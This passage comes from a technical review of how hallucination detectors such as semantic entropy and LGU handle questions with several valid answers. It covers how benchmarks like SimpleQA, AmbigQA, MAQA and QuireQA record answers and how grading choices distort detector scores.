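A fairer comparison is with simply asking the model, using the prompt that allows it to call a question ambiguous. ARCHIVE improves both scores by about 16 points over that baseline. With an F1 of 61.3, it still makes many mistakes on ambiguous questions. F1 rose to 76.8 when the researchers supplied documents that contained the relevant facts, which suggests that missing or wrong answers from the language model cause many of the errors.

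ARCHIVE also did better than the other methods on 1,000 questions derived from TriviaQA, with an F1 of 79.2 on ambiguous questions and 69.0 on unambiguous ones. Many of the ambiguous questions lack a detail, as in "Who directed that movie?", so they differ from questions about shared names.

Researchers measured the grid's contribution with an ablation, a test in which they remove part of a system. On all types of question, with documents supplied where available, the full program had an average F1 of 85.6 over the four classes. Without the grid, using only the text of the question, it scored 80.7. Much of the classification therefore comes from the question's wording. For example, "How can I sleep well at night?" looks open-ended even without comparing answers to it.

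### Inventions can agree and true answers can conflict

Both methods depend on contradictions, but a set of answers can be false without containing any. For example, Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B what the protein STARD10 does. The reference answer is that it transfers lipids. One sampled answer was that it regulates the cell's internal skeleton, another that it inhibits an enzyme involved in meiosis, and a third that it controls how the liver handles lipids.

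None of the three answers matches the reference answer, but they do not contradict each other, because a protein can have several functions. Semantic entropy correctly flags them because their different meanings put them in three groups, which gives a discrete entropy of 1.10 nats. LGU gives the same score if the entailment model labels every pair neutral, but a detector that counted only contradictions would give 0.

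Made-up answers about famous people are often compatible with each other too. A model could credit someone with four awards, books or honorary posts that do not exist, and none would contradict the others. True answers also vary most on these subjects.

Shared names cause the opposite problem. Two men named Michael Jordan were born in different years. Answers that give these two years are both right, but they contradict each other unless they identify the man they refer to. LGU then doubles the score, which makes a false alarm more likely than with semantic entropy.

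The table compares LGU with a score based only on contradictions, which is the density multiplied by the pooled entropy. The values again depend on the assumptions that the labels are correct and that the two birth years for Michael Jordan come up equally often.

| Answers | How many are true? | Semantic entropy | LGU | D × H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin: scientist, diplomat, printer, writer | All | 1.28 | 1.28 | 0 |
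| Franklin: lawyer, painter, surgeon, priest | None | 1.28 | 1.28 | 0 |
| Engraver: Leeds, Hull, York, Derby | 4 of 10 at most | 1.28 | 2.56 | 1.28 |
| Engraver: Leeds or Hull, equally often | Half at most | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| Michael Jordan: 1963, 1956 | All | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.69 |

Neither score separates Franklin's true occupations from invented ones, or Michael Jordan's two birth years from guesses between two towns. Whether answers contradict each other depends mostly on the kind of question. Different birthplaces for one person always conflict and different occupations seldom do, whether or not the model has learned the facts. Knowing the kind of question is useful, but when a question allows several compatible answers, the density is 0 for both true and invented answers, so the detector can use only entropy.

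Clarifying the question before checking for contradictions could help with shared names. A program could first specify which Michael Jordan the question is about, as in the method of Hou and colleagues, and then compare only answers about the same man. The two birth years would no longer count as a contradiction, but different birthplaces for the same engraver still would. Neither paper tests this combination, and it would still miss made-up answers that don't contradict each other.

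### How reliable are the entailment labels?

The scores in the tables above assume perfect labels, which no entailment model provides. LGU uses DeBERTa-large, and its developers checked whether the model's labels follow two rules of logic. If A entails B and B entails C, then A must entail C, and the labels followed this rule in 97.0% of 4,863 cases. If A contradicts B, then B must contradict A, and the labels followed this rule for 92.8% of 5,339 pairs.

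These figures measure whether the labels are consistent, not whether they are correct. A model that labelled every pair a contradiction would always follow the second rule, even though it could not tell contradictory answers from compatible ones.

Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 as the entailment model for their main experiments because, when they compared models, its labels agreed well with human judgement. They found that DeBERTa recognised slightly fewer entailments than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they loosened their grouping rule for biographies. In LGU, a missed entailment leaves a year and a full date as separate roots, so the false alarm remains.

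False contradictions would do more harm on questions about people. Franklin's four occupations form six pairs. If the entailment model wrongly labels one pair a contradiction, LGU rises from 1.28 to 1.49. It rises to 1.92 with three wrong labels and to 2.56 with all six, the same score as for the engraver's four birthplaces.

An example from *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* shows how this could happen. When asked who plays Ducky in the television series *NCIS*, a model named five different actors, none of them the reference answer, David McCallum. LGU was 1.23, almost exactly twice the semantic entropy of 0.61, which suggests that DeBERTa treated the names as contradictory. That label was helpful here because all the answers were wrong, but "Who played Spider-Man?" has the same form, and its three right answers might well receive the same label.

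A detector can also make the reverse error and miss a conflict that is apparent only to someone who knows the relevant facts. QuireQA includes the ambiguous question "What does Billy Preston play?" The answer is the piano for the musician and basketball for the athlete. Both answers could be true of one man, so an entailment model could reasonably label them neutral. To see the conflict, one must know that they describe two people and that neither answer fits both.

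Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Standard training teaches entailment models to compare sentences, so a model that lacks facts about the people involved may give real conflicts a low contradiction score. ARCHIVE can rescale that score to suit the question but cannot supply the missing facts. Lee and colleagues suggest using entailment models with more knowledge of the world.

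## How should an evaluation set record several valid answers?

Researchers test detectors on evaluation sets, which are collections of questions with reference answers. To recognise a false alarm, they need a reference list that contains every valid answer. If the list for Franklin's occupation contains only "printer", the reply "diplomat" counts as an error, and a detector that flags it appears to be right.

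People who build evaluation sets have handled questions with several valid answers in five ways: leaving them out, rewriting them, listing every valid answer, estimating how common each answer is, and labeling the kind of variety among the answers.

### Leaving the questions out

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short questions with one indisputable answer each. Question writers had to specify the kind of answer they wanted. They could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" are both right, but they could ask in which city. They had to ask "what year" or "what date" instead of "when". Answers also had to stay the same over time, so a question about a television character's partner had to name the season.

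A second person answered each question without seeing the first answer, and judged whether only one answer was possible. The researchers dropped the question if the two answers differed or the second person saw a problem. A third person then answered 1,000 of the remaining questions. The researchers traced 28 of this person's mismatches to faults in the questions or reference answers, and estimated the set's error rate at about 3%. One of these questions had two right answers, because John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

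Google researchers later cut the set to 1,000 questions. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, report how many questions each step removed:

| Reason for removal | Questions removed |
|---|---|
| Same source page as another question | 1,231 |
| Close resemblance to another question | 431 |
| Publisher of a source page restricts its use by AI companies | 809 |
| Balance of topics and answer types | 637 |
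| Clear ambiguity, or sources that support different answers | 101 |
| Sources that give different numbers | 44 |
| Too easy for leading models | 73 |

The 101 questions made up 8.3% of those left at that stage, well above the 3% that OpenAI had estimated. The two groups applied different criteria, but the earlier steps may also have raised the share, because Haas and colleagues preferred to keep questions that three leading models had all got wrong. A faulty reference answer would often make even an easy question look hard.

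They did keep some variety in numerical answers. For the longitude of Lilongwe, for example, the reference answer is 33.7738, but anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022 counts as correct.

Leaving out questions with several valid answers is sensible when measuring how many single facts a model can recall, and it makes grading easy. The practice was still in use at the end of 2025. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) limited each of their 2,104 recall questions to one fact, although they chose topics that many users ask about.

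This policy removes the questions researchers need to study false alarms caused by varied correct answers. A detector could score well on SimpleQA and still flag most true answers about Franklin's careers as made-up.

### Rewriting the question until one answer remains

Questions with several answers are common in real use. For *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) paid workers to search English Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. When a question had several answers, the workers wrote a version of it for each one, changing only what was needed to rule out the others.

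One question was how many career sacks, an American football statistic, Clay Matthews has. It became two questions, one about Clay Matthews Jr. (answer: 69.5) and one about Clay Matthews III (answer: 91.5).

| Part of the data set | Questions | Workers per question | Share with several answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10,036 | One | 47% |
| Development | 2,002 | Two, usually with a third to check | 51% |
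| Test | 2,004 | Two, usually with a third to check | 56% |

Min and colleagues attribute the lower share in the training part to its single worker, who was more likely to miss answers. The test questions came from a different pool with more hard questions, so their higher share does not show that the workers were more thorough.

Shared names cause only some of the ambiguity. When the researchers sorted 100 items by type of ambiguity, 23% involved who or what a name referred to, and 39% involved which event the question was about.

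Workers usually had to run several searches and read several pages for each question. Pay was $0.75 a question for finding answers and $0.15 for checking them. If each worker received the full rate, pay for the whole set was about $14,000.

Each rewritten question has one right answer, so it suits consistency checks. It can also serve as a ready-made clarification for Hou and colleagues' method.

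But a test that uses only the rewritten questions misses the same false alarms as one that omits ambiguous questions. To count those false alarms, researchers have to ask the model the original question and accept a correct answer to any of its rewritten versions.

Rewriting the question also works better for separate readings than for facets of a single reading. The question of where *Snow White and the Huntsman* was filmed became three questions, about the beach scenes (Marloes Sands Beach), the castle (Gateholm island) and the main filming (the United Kingdom). All three answers are true together, and the beach and the island are both in the United Kingdom. Someone who asked the original question probably wasn't thinking of any of these narrower ones.

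### Listing every answer

MAQA keeps such questions whole and pairs each with a full list of answers. Yang and colleagues built 592 of its 642 factual questions from Natural Questions, the collection of Google searches behind AmbigQA, in four stages:

1. They kept questions that had more than one recorded answer.
2. GPT-4-turbo discarded those that really called for a single answer, or reworded them to request several.
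3. The model checked the results and removed ambiguous questions.
4. The researchers reviewed the remaining questions by hand and checked every answer.

These questions have 4.5 answers on average. The researchers wrote the other 50 factual questions to test long lists, such as the members of the Commonwealth of Nations.

Only the factual questions among MAQA's 2,042 resemble a question about Elizabeth II's children, so the part useful for studying people and names is smaller than the total. Each commonsense question combines 5 to 15 yes-or-no questions and asks which have the answer "yes", and the mathematical questions have several numerical solutions.

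Full lists suit questions that have a finite set of answers that are easy to look up. Even then, a list may need a date. Gabon and Togo joined the Commonwealth in 2022, so a grader using a list from 2021 would mark both as errors.

The third stage removed ambiguous questions, so MAQA contains few, if any, shared names and can't be used to test how a detector handles the two Michael Jordans. Its answer lists also don't distinguish the answer most people would expect from an obscure one.

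### Adding frequencies

MAQA* and AmbigQA* record how often each answer occurs in text. To build them, Tomov and colleagues first had GPT-4.1 mini reword every question to ask for exactly one answer. The model also picked a keyword that should appear wherever the fact is stated, such as "Apple" for a question about who founded the company.

They then searched 65 million short passages of English Wikipedia for those containing both the keyword and each answer. Some matches do not state the fact. For example, "Steve Jobs was the CEO of Apple" contains both terms but does not say that he founded the company. They therefore used a second model, Gemma 3 12B, to check up to 1,000 passages per answer and keep those that stated the fact. An answer's frequency is its share of the remaining passages.

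To check the counts, the researchers repeated the search in RedPajama and The Pile. They compared the resulting frequencies with those from Wikipedia using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.69. The average divergence was between 0.05 and 0.09, so the sources largely agree. The check against The Pile covers fewer questions, because that method produced frequencies for only 120 from MAQA* and 861 from AmbigQA*.

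Frequencies for a single question can still be rough. The fire triangle frequencies come from 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen. If these were a random sample, each share would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the differences are too small to rank the three answers.

Most of this work is automatic, so it mainly takes computing time. The method suits studies of whether a model's answers match the frequencies in its training text. It is less suitable for finding false answers, because a model can depart from those frequencies without making a mistake.

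The method also leaves out some rare answers, because the researchers discarded any question with a listed answer that no passage supported. If a list of Franklin's occupations included one that no passage stated, they would discard the whole question. The remaining questions therefore tend to have well-documented answers, but a detector may be most likely to wrongly flag a model's true answer when few people have written about it.

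### Labelling the kind of variety

In QuireQA, Lee and colleagues labeled each question by type and used the type to decide how many answers to store. The 4,703 questions come from web searches, AmbigQA, the AmbER sets of shared names, and instructions people wrote for training chatbots.

| Class | Questions | Answers stored |
|---|---|---|
| Surface-detectable ambiguity | 1,512 | None |
| Knowledge-dependent ambiguity | 737 | The answers under each reading |
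| Closed unambiguity | 1,458 | The full set |
| Open unambiguity | 996 | One representative answer |

The researchers decided whether two answers belonged to one reading by imagining both in a single reply. If neither made the other wrong, irrelevant or misleading, they shared a reading. By this rule, the filming locations in a list share a reading, as do a mountain peak and the country it is in, or a band and its singer when the question is who sings a song.

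This rule conflicts with earlier practice. Min and colleagues treat "Who sings the song what a beautiful name it is?" as ambiguous because the answer could be the group Hillsong Live or Brooke Ligertwood, who sings lead on the song. When Lee and colleagues applied their own rule to 1,679 AmbigQA questions, they relabelled 206 as unambiguous and 15 as ambiguous. Judging from their final counts, about 600 of the questions had originally been labelled ambiguous, so roughly a third of those labels changed.

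QuireQA is well suited to testing whether a chatbot responds with a clarifying question when one is needed. It took a lot of expert time to make, because the researchers inspected every question themselves and collected 3,299 supporting passages for 680 of them.

The set is less useful for counting false alarms on open questions. It records only one tip for organising a desk, so another good tip would not match the recorded answer. The set also omits questions whose answers change over time, and ambiguous names that lead to the same answer whichever meaning is intended.

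The table shows how each policy would probably treat the question "What is Michael Jordan known for?"

| Policy | Treatment of the question | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | A narrower question with one answer takes its place, or nothing does | Measuring recall of single facts |
| Rewrite it | It becomes a separate question about each man | Testing clarification, and what a model knows about each reading |
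| List every answer | The ambiguity check removes it | Questions with a finite, easily checked list |
| Add frequencies | "What is one thing Michael Jordan is known for?", with a share for each answer | Comparing a model's answers with its training text |
| Label the kind | Knowledge-dependent ambiguity, with answers for each man | Testing when to ask the user |

### A complete record for Michael Jordan

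None of the five policies gives researchers enough information to count false alarms on this question. QuireQA's format is a good starting point because it stores each answer under the reading it belongs to. The record below adds accepted wordings, levels of detail, dates, sources and a note on completeness. Suitable sources include the NBA's profile of the player and the computer scientist's faculty page at the University of California, Berkeley.

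| Field | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|
| Who it is | Basketball player, born 1963 | Computer scientist, born 1956 |
| Accepted names | Michael Jordan, Michael Jeffrey Jordan, MJ | Michael Jordan, Michael I. Jordan |
| Clarified question | What is Michael Jordan, the basketball player, known for? | What is Michael Jordan, the computer scientist, known for? |
| Main answer | Basketball | Machine learning |
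| Accepted wordings | "Playing basketball", "being a basketball star" | "Machine learning research", "his work in machine learning" |
| More detailed answers | Winning six NBA championships with the Chicago Bulls | Helping to develop latent Dirichlet allocation, a method for finding topics in texts |
| Too general | "Sport" | "Science" |
| Other facets | Air Jordan shoes, the film *Space Jam*, a season of minor-league baseball | Statistics |
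| Date of validity | No limit for the answers above; "majority owner of Charlotte's NBA team" only from 2010 to 2023 | No limit |
| Sources | NBA profile for the basketball answers; the other facets each need their own | Faculty page; the 2003 paper on latent Dirichlet allocation |
| Is the list of answers complete? | No, the question is open | No, the question is open |

The record also needs a note that its list of readings is incomplete. Other men are named Michael Jordan, and someone asking about the actor Michael B. Jordan might leave out the initial. Whoever compiles the record has to decide whether that reading is reasonable and write down the decision.

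Listing the correct answers separately for each man stops a grader from accepting a reply that combines facts about both, such as "He is known for six NBA championships and his work on machine learning". That reply would pass if all the correct answers were in a single list.

The record sets "basketball" as the minimum level of detail for the player. Nobody can list in advance every true answer that is more specific.

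Only one answer here needs a date. "He is the majority owner of Charlotte's NBA team" was true in 2015 and is false in 2026, although "he used to own the team" is still true. Without such dates, answers can become outdated, as AmbigQA shows. For questions about the latest event of some kind, workers recorded up to three events before 1 January 2018, so the answers to "When does the new Family Guy season come out?" end with a season from 2017.

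It also helps to mark which answers a good reply must contain. Cheng and colleagues did this in a separate test with about 1,500 questions on images, where annotators divided the relevant facts into essential and non-essential. For the basketball player, they would mark the sport as essential but not the shoes.

The note on completeness determines how to grade an answer that isn't on the list. For a year of birth, the list under each reading is complete, so any other year is wrong. When the question is what someone is known for, an unlisted answer may be a correct one that nobody thought of, so a person should check it before counting it as an error.

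### How much annotators agree

Two careful people will sometimes record different answers to the same question. When Min and colleagues compared two workers' answer lists for each development question, the average F1 was 60.8 out of 100. For comparison, if one worker lists two answers and the other finds only one of them, F1 is 67.

The lists matched exactly for 37% of the questions. For another 39%, they differed but the checkers accepted both. For the remaining 24%, one worker had missed an answer or included a wrong one. Both lists were therefore acceptable in more than half of the mismatches, which suggests that many questions have no single correct record.

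Checking raised agreement considerably. On a sample of 50 checked questions, the workers' final lists had an average F1 of 89.0 against the researchers' own lists.

Agreement on labels looks higher. Two of the researchers behind QuireQA independently classified 150 questions and agreed on 88%. But 50 of those questions belonged to the surface-detectable class, which is easy to recognise. If the two agreed on all 50, they agreed on 82% of the other 100. Both knew the definitions well, so outside annotators might agree less often.

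### What audits have found

In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), Seo, Han and colleagues audited 1,749 items from 14 fact-verification benchmarks, where the task is to decide whether a document supports a statement. They found that 159 items (9.1%) were ambiguous and 117 (6.7%) had the wrong label.

Names caused some of the ambiguity. In one item, the verdict depended on whether the reader knew that "United" and "Red Devils" both refer to Manchester United. In others, the statement gave a person's full name but the document did not. The most common problem, in 38% of the ambiguous items, was that the document was incomplete or too indirect to support a clear verdict.

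The figure of 9.1% is a minimum for two reasons. Before the audit, a language model had removed about 42% of the original items because the statement was ambiguous or impossible to verify by itself, as in "This is not considered overpopulation." The researchers also inspected only 344 items by hand, all of them cases where at least one of four models had disagreed with the recorded label and given reasons that three other checks accepted. They therefore missed any ambiguous item on which all four models matched the label.

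In the first round, the two annotators assigned to each of the 344 items agreed on only 52.4%. These items were selected because they looked doubtful, so agreement on the full set would probably be higher. Even so, correcting the errors moved MiniCheck, a small model built for fact verification, from second to fifth among the nine models compared.

The 9.1% shows that widely used benchmarks contain many items on which competent readers disagree. It does not apply directly to questions about famous people, because these items are not questions with several right answers.

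### Finding the missing answers

The 2026 audit behind QuireQA gives a more direct estimate of how often answer lists are incomplete. Lee and colleagues started with 2,000 AmbigQA questions and set aside 321 whose answers change over time. Of the remaining 1,679, they added missing answers to 56 (3.3%) and corrected wrong or outdated answers for 73 (4.3%).

An earlier check suggests a similar rate. For 29.4% of the development questions, the answer recorded in Natural Questions was missing from AmbigQA's list. Min and colleagues examined 50 of these cases and found that AmbigQA's list was right in 92% of them and lacked a reasonable answer in the other 8%. For example, for the question of what year computers first contained chips, AmbigQA recorded only 1962, the year of a prototype, although the year of the first production machine is also a fair answer. Applying the 8% to the 29.4% implies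 that at least 2.4% of the development lists were incomplete.

Both rates are probably too low, because each check found only the omissions that somebody noticed. Answer lists for famous people are likely to be even less complete. AmbigQA's questions have about two answers on average, while a biography of Franklin could supply a dozen occupations, and no authority has settled which ones count.

Models can help find the gaps. Seo and colleagues report that annotating an item took about four minutes. At that rate, one person would need 23 hours for the 344 selected items, compared with 117 hours for all 1,749. Builders of an evaluation set could use a similar approach for lists of answers by collecting replies from several models, setting aside those already listed, and having a person check the rest against a source. They would then add each true answer to the record with its source and date.

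This procedure finds only the answers that the models give. Models tend to choose the best-known person with a given name, so they might never mention the computer scientist when asked about Michael Jordan. The search for readings should therefore begin with another source, such as the Wikipedia page that lists people with that name.

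## How should answers and detectors be scored when several answers are valid?

A grader, either a person or a program, marks a model's answers right or wrong by comparing them with reference answers. Researchers use these marks to score both the model and any detector meant to predict the model's errors. If the references include only one of several valid answers, the grader can mark the others wrong, and a bad detector can score well by flagging them.

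Suppose a test has 50 questions with three valid answers each, but the answer key lists only one of them. A model gives each valid answer a third of the time, so it is always right. About 17 of its answers match the key by chance, and the grader marks the other 33 wrong.

The sampled answers vary, so a consistency-based detector flags all 50 questions. Its precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, appears to be 33/50, or 66%, but is actually zero because all the flagged answers are correct.

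### How a missing reference inflates the AUROC

Adding 50 questions that have one valid answer each brings the total to 100. Semantic entropy is 0 when the model always gives the same answer and ln 3 (1.10 nats) when it splits evenly among three answers. The table gives the AUROC of semantic entropy over all 100 questions, counting ties as half.

| The model's answers to the 50 single-answer questions | AUROC, all valid answers on file | AUROC, one answer on file |
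|---|---|---|
| All right, with no variation | None, as there are no errors | 0.87 |
| 40 right with no variation, 10 wrong and varying among three answers | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 40 right with no variation, 10 wrong and always the same | 0.22 | 0.73 |

In the last row, the detector ranks answers far worse than chance but appears fairly useful. This happens because having more valid answers makes the model's answers vary more and also makes them less likely to match the single reference.

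Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, proved in general that grading errors unrelated to a detector's risk scores only add noise, while errors correlated with the scores systematically favour some detectors over others. In their example, some detectors give long answers higher risk scores, and graders that count shared words give long answers lower marks. With such graders, simply counting the tokens in an answer competed well with real detectors, but it came last when a language model did the grading.

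For grading errors that strike at random, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula. If the grader reverses each mark with probability p, then

noisy AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p.

If a grader mislabels 10% of answers at random, a true AUROC of 0.80 drops to 0.74 when right and wrong answers are equally common. If only one answer in ten is wrong, half of the answers the grader marks wrong are really right, and the AUROC drops to about 0.65. Random grading errors therefore make a detector look worse than it is, but valid answers missing from the reference list can make it look better.

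Missing reference answers can also lower a detector's score. If a model always calls Franklin a diplomat and the reference file lists only "printer", the grader marks the answer wrong. The entropy is 0, so the detector rates the answer as reliable and loses credit, even though the answer is true. Which effect is larger depends on how much the model's answers vary.

On questions with one clear answer, a few marking errors hardly matter. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that correcting two marks after an audit raised the AUROC of its detector, a probe of the model's internal state, from 0.9621 to 0.9624.

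### Three rules for scoring answers

The right scoring rule depends on what the question asks for. The first judges of *Britain's Got Talent* were Simon Cowell, Piers Morgan and Amanda Holden, and small changes to a question about them can illustrate all three rules.

When a question requires only one answer, such as "Name one judge from the first season of *Britain's Got Talent*", the grader should check whether the answer belongs to the valid set. Any of the three judges' names scores 1. "David Walliams" scores 0, because he joined the show in 2012. Naming different valid judges on different tries doesn't affect the score.

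The correct answer to "Who were the judges in the first season of *Britain's Got Talent*?" is a list, so scoring a model's answer needs two measures. Precision is the share of the model's names that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct names that the model gave.

| Reply | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowell, Morgan, Holden | 100% | 100% | 100 |
| Cowell | 100% | 33% | 50 |
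| Cowell, Holden, Walliams, Alesha Dixon | 50% | 67% | 57 |

Precision shows how much of the list is false, and recall shows how many correct names are missing. F1 combines them, and here it ranks a list with two false names above a reply with no false names. Studies of confabulation should therefore report precision separately. Yang and colleagues made it their main measure because they wanted to know how far a user can rely on each item. A model can raise recall by guessing many names, even if most of them are wrong.

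"Who were the judges in the first season of *Got Talent*?" is ambiguous because many countries have their own version of the show. The American version began in 2006 with David Hasselhoff, Brandy Norwood and Piers Morgan. Suppose the people who wrote the record accept only this version and one other. A reply is then scored by coverage, the share of accepted readings for which it gives a correct answer and makes clear which reading the answer belongs to.

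| Reply | Is each name right under some reading? | Readings covered |
|---|---|---|
| "On the British show, Cowell, Morgan and Holden" | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| "In Britain, Cowell, Morgan and Holden; in America, Hasselhoff, Norwood and Morgan" | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| "Cowell, Hasselhoff and Morgan" | Yes | 0 of 2 |
| "Do you mean the British or the American show?" | No names given | 0 of 2, but asks |

Coverage measures whether the reply would help the asker whichever show they had in mind. An answer that gives only the British panel is incomplete but true, so it should not count as a confabulation. The mixed panel in the third row is false as a whole.

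The clarifying question in the last row needs its own mark. Haas and colleagues kept SimpleQA's three marks of correct, incorrect and not attempted. Under that scheme, asking which show the user means would presumably count as not attempted, the same as giving up.

### Scoring the detector

Researchers have to grade the answer the user would receive against the full set of valid answers before they can count a detector's false alarms and missed errors. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that the detector flags.

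A single average can conceal where the false alarms are. Suppose a test yields 1,000 right answers and uses the same threshold throughout:

| Kind of question | Right answers | Flagged | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One valid answer | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| Many facets, such as Franklin's occupation | 150 | 60 | 40% |
| Several bearers of a name, such as Michael Jordan | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 110 | 11% |

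The overall rate of 11% looks low, but the detector flags 40% of true answers about people with several careers. The separate rates also need to be measured on enough questions. With 50 right answers, the 20% in the third row has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Narrowing the margin on the 40% to 5 points would take about 370 right answers.

Researchers should set the detector's threshold before the test, using questions that are not in the test. They should use the same threshold for every kind of question, unless the detector can identify the kind itself. Otherwise they give the detector information it would not have in actual use.

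Testing whether fame causes false alarms requires comparing famous and obscure people on the same relation. Comparing Franklin's occupation with an engraver's birthplace changes both the fame of the person and the number of valid answers. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) balances fame by using 300 of the most-viewed and 300 of the least-viewed Wikipedia pages. But a model wrote the questions from each article, so the questions for the two groups may cover different things. This matters little for the paper's purpose, which was to compare short and long answers to the same question.

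A better way to study false alarms is to ask for the birthplace and occupation of everyone in both groups. Suppose the false-alarm rate rises from 5% on birthplaces to 35% on occupations for famous people, but only from 8% to 12% for obscure people. That pattern would point to the number of facets as the cause, because fame alone does not raise the rate on birthplaces.

Such a test needs many more questions about obscure people than about famous ones to collect the same number of right answers. Cheang and colleagues measured a small Llama model's accuracy at 5% on the least-read subjects and 52% on the most-read. At those rates, collecting 100 right answers for each group would take about 2,000 questions about obscure people and 190 about famous ones.

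The test should also include made-up answers that don't contradict each other, such as a model calling Franklin a lawyer, a painter, a surgeon and a priest. If every wrong answer in the test is a birthplace or a date, a detector that only checks for contradictions will catch all the varying errors and seem to have solved the problem. Researchers should report separately how many of the compatible made-up answers a detector catches.

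These made-up answers should come from the model being tested, because nobody knows how widely its answers would have varied around one that a researcher wrote. One way to collect them is to ask the model about the awards or honorary posts of little-known people, then check that the awards or posts it names don't exist.

### What automatic graders get wrong

Most researchers grade answers with a program, and the choice of program can change which detector ranks highest. Ielanskyi and colleagues tested this by picking, for each detector, the grader that made it look best. Perplexity then ranked among the top three detectors in 44% of comparisons, up from 12.5% with an average of several graders. Semantic entropy rose from 12.5% to 33%.

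Language models are the best automatic graders so far. Santilli and colleagues compared seven graders with human marks on 450 answers, using four annotators for each answer, and found that language models agreed with people most closely. Several audits have measured how often they go wrong:

- Obaid ul Islam and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with a human annotator on 92.0% of short answers and 94.8% of long ones.
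- *VisualNeedle* (2026), a test of finding small details in crowded images, reports 96.4% agreement on 1,800 answers. The grader accepted 61 answers that people marked wrong and rejected 3 that people marked right. That is 6.1% of the wrong answers and 0.4% of the right ones.
- In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, people reviewed 214 answers that did not match a reference word for word, and confirmed the grader's decision on 210.

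These graders seldom reject a right answer, but the audits mostly cover questions with one expected answer, so they show little about how often a grader rejects a true answer that is missing from the list. The third audit found one clear case of a rejected right answer, and a defective reference had caused it.

Reference answers are sometimes wrong or incomplete. *VersionRAG* (2025), a study of questions about documents that exist in several versions, checked 120 reference answers and found two wrong and two partly correct. One of the partly correct answers covered only one version, although the question didn't specify one, which is the same mistake as listing only one Michael Jordan.

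Such faults matter more as models improve. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (2026) examined a strong system that failed on only 25 of 470 questions in at least one of two runs. Among the system's remaining failures, it found one clearly wrong reference answer and seven borderline ones. On another question, one system left a fee out of a total and answered $220, while another included the fee and answered $720. The grader marked only $720 correct, though the two systems had read the question differently.

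The grader's instructions affect how it scores an unlisted answer. A grader that must compare each answer with the reference "printer" should reject "diplomat". One that may also use what it learned in training will probably accept "diplomat", but it might also accept some plausible made-up answers. This risk is greatest when a model grades its own answers, because it is likely to make the same mistakes in both roles.

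Answers are also hard to grade when their level of detail differs from the reference's. To find weak points, Haas and colleagues had SimpleQA's grader mark each answer ten times at a high temperature, then read the answers whose marks varied most. Correct answers with extra information were a recurring problem. Asked who governed Assam from February to May 1949, a model correctly named Sri Prakasa but added that he stayed in office until May 1950. A grader could be similarly inconsistent on a reply that lists three of Franklin's careers when the reference gives only one.

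Approximate numbers were another problem. The reference answer for how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify in an hour was 200, but a model answered three a minute, or 180 an hour. Haas and colleagues replaced a general instruction about significant figures with an explicit range for each number. They also corrected dates in the file that were too precise or not precise enough for the question.

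A grader needs both the most detailed true answer and the least detail that still answers the question. If the only reference for Einstein's birthplace is "Germany", a grader that accepts any answer entailing the reference will rightly accept "Ulm, Germany", but it will also accept "Munich, Germany", which is false. It could catch this error if it also had "Ulm, Germany" as a reference.

The same program should not both group the answers and grade them. Suppose an entailment model does both and treats "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers. This mistake raises the semantic entropy and also causes the full date to be marked wrong, so the detector appears to have caught an error when the answer was correct. Santilli and colleagues warn that such overlap can inflate a detector's score, though they expect the effect to be small if the errors are rare.

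Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend computing the AUROC with several graders and averaging the results. With one grader, the standard deviation of the estimate could reach 0.04, and using four graders roughly halved it. Averaging does not help when valid answers are missing from the reference list, because all the graders use the same list.

### Checking an answer that is not on the list

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) shows the work involved in checking an unlisted answer. Three annotators checked each of 1,913 claims that models made in answer to 85 questions about misleading stories on Japanese social media. They had about nine web pages per claim, all from sources that an outside institution had vetted.

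| Verdict | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| The evidence supports the claim | 48.6% |
| The evidence contradicts it | 13.1% |
| Not enough evidence either way | 29.2% |
| Not something evidence could settle, such as an opinion | 9.1% |

The third row matters most for scoring because a grader that allows only right and wrong has no category for these claims. The shares would differ for questions about people, but an obscure occupation could easily fall in that row too.

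A fair score can leave an answer open when the evidence doesn't settle whether it is right. If 60 of 100 answers are on the list, and the evidence supports another 25, contradicts 5 and leaves 10 unsettled, the model's accuracy is between 85% and 95%. Researchers can also calculate a detector's false-alarm rate twice, counting the unsettled answers first as right and then as wrong.

Checking cost about $7.50 a claim, so checking the 33 rejected answers in the opening example would cost about $250. A language model would be cheaper, but all six that Niwa and colleagues tested were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones. A grader of short answers has to judge the direct claims. People therefore still need to check a sample of answers, including some that the automatic checker accepted and some that it rejected.

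### Tests that require a right answer every time

Some recent benchmarks score consistency directly. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four closely related ones. Two measures give very different pictures of a model:

- pass@4 counts a question as solved if at least one of four tries is right.
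- pass⁴ counts it only if all four tries are right.

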